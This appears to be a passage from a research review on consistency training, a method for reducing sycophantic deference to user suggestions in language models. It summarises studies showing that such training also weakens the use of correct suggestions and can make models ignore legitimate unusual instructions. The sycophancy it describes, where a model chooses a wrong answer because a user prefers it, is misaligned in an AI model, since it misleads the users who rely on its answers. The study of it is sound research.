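The training reduced the effect of suggestions by 86% and the effect of the eight other influences by an average of 37%. Some of that 37% reduction would have happened anyway, since the control model improved by 12%. Training on answers without reasoning also reduced bias in the model's reasoning, but by a smaller amount (30%).

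The transfer was weak for arguments, which resemble slanted documents more than the other influences do because they also give the model sentences to reuse. Training on slanted excerpts might work better, but none of these experiments included it. It would be easy to set up, because the training target is the model's answer to the tweet without the excerpt.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four Gemma models. They also tried a version that trains the model to keep its internal activity, rather than its output, the same with and without the suggestion. Both versions made the models less likely to choose a wrong option that a user preferred, without lowering their scores on ordinary exam questions. Gemini was tested only with thinking switched off, so its results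 don't show how the training would combine with trained reasoning.

Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. The original experiment by Chua and colleagues showed signs of this. They gave their model tasks that required following a user's unusual instructions, such as repeating a text exactly, including its small mistakes. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, while the control's fell by only about three points. They suspect that the model had started to ignore instructions that looked misleading.

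### Resistance to good information

Most tests of consistency training can't detect this cost because they contain only wrong suggestions. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), for example, every suggestion in the sycophancy test points to a wrong answer, so a model that ignored all users' suggestions would get a perfect score for resistance.

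A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model is right on a share a of questions without help, users' suggestions are right on a share q, and the two are independent. When a suggestion differs from its own answer, the model follows it with probability f, whether or not it is right. Good suggestions then correct q(1 − a)f of all answers, and bad ones spoil (1 − q)af, so

change in accuracy = q(1 − a)f − (1 − q)af = f(q − a)

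Following users' suggestions raises a model's accuracy if users are right more often than the model, and lowers it otherwise. In a test with only wrong suggestions, the best policy for any model is to ignore the user.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested both sides. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four kinds of consistency training. These included the two that Irpan and colleagues compared and the method from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), which rewards a model for choosing an option equally often with and without the suggestion. They measured two rates:

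- *Harmful-cue following*: among questions the model answers correctly without a suggestion, the share on which a wrong suggestion makes it choose the suggested option.
- *Helpful-cue following*: among questions it answers wrongly without a suggestion, the share on which a correct suggestion makes it answer correctly.

In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, training lowered the helpful rate 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the harmful rate. In the eighth, it barely lowered the harmful rate. Good training would lower the harmful rate and mostly preserve the helpful one. On questions the models got wrong without help, correct and wrong suggestions lost about the same amount of influence.

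The researchers tried to fix this by using the correct answers to choose the training examples. The model then kept more of the benefit of correct suggestions, but it was also less resistant to wrong ones.

This is less of a failure than it sounds for bare suggestions. "I think the answer is B" contains no evidence, so a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for judging whether the suggestion is correct. Whether it should follow the suggestion depends mostly on how reliable users are. The result would be more worrying if models also ignored good evidence, which these experiments didn't test. Studies of other methods offer some evidence. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* reports that training only for resistance damages a model's ability to accept correct answers. Gupta and colleagues also cite work in which a model trained on suggestions that were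 right half the time kept its performance when the suggestion was right.

Removing opinions from the prompt also removes the benefit of correct ones. With Weston and Sukhbaatar's procedure, the model no longer did better when the user suggested the correct answer. Balancing may preserve more of this benefit, because the model still receives the evidence from both sides.

Gupta and colleagues found another weakness that standard tests miss. During training, they had placed every suggestion before the question. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect on either model. Placing suggestions at several positions during training made Chua and colleagues' method work for suggestions at the end too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for suggestions at the beginning.

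A test for stance detection can't simply compare correct and wrong suggestions, since an excerpt's slant can favour the right label only by luck. It should vary the excerpt's slant and its facts separately. Researchers could collect tweets that are hard to understand without a particular fact, like the one about Benghazi, and write four excerpts for each: favourable or hostile to the target, and with or without the fact. Two numbers would then describe a remedy:

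- *Pull of the slant*: the measure D proposed earlier for comparing reasoning with warnings.
- *Use of the fact*: accuracy with the fact in the excerpt, minus accuracy without it.

Suppose that without any remedy the pull is 20% and the fact adds 30 points of accuracy. Two remedies each lower the pull to 5%, but one keeps 28 of those points and the other keeps only 4. They would score the same on a test of resistance alone, although the second has mostly taught the model to ignore the excerpt. The researchers should run the test with the excerpt before the tweet and again with it after, since a remedy that works in one position may fail in the other.
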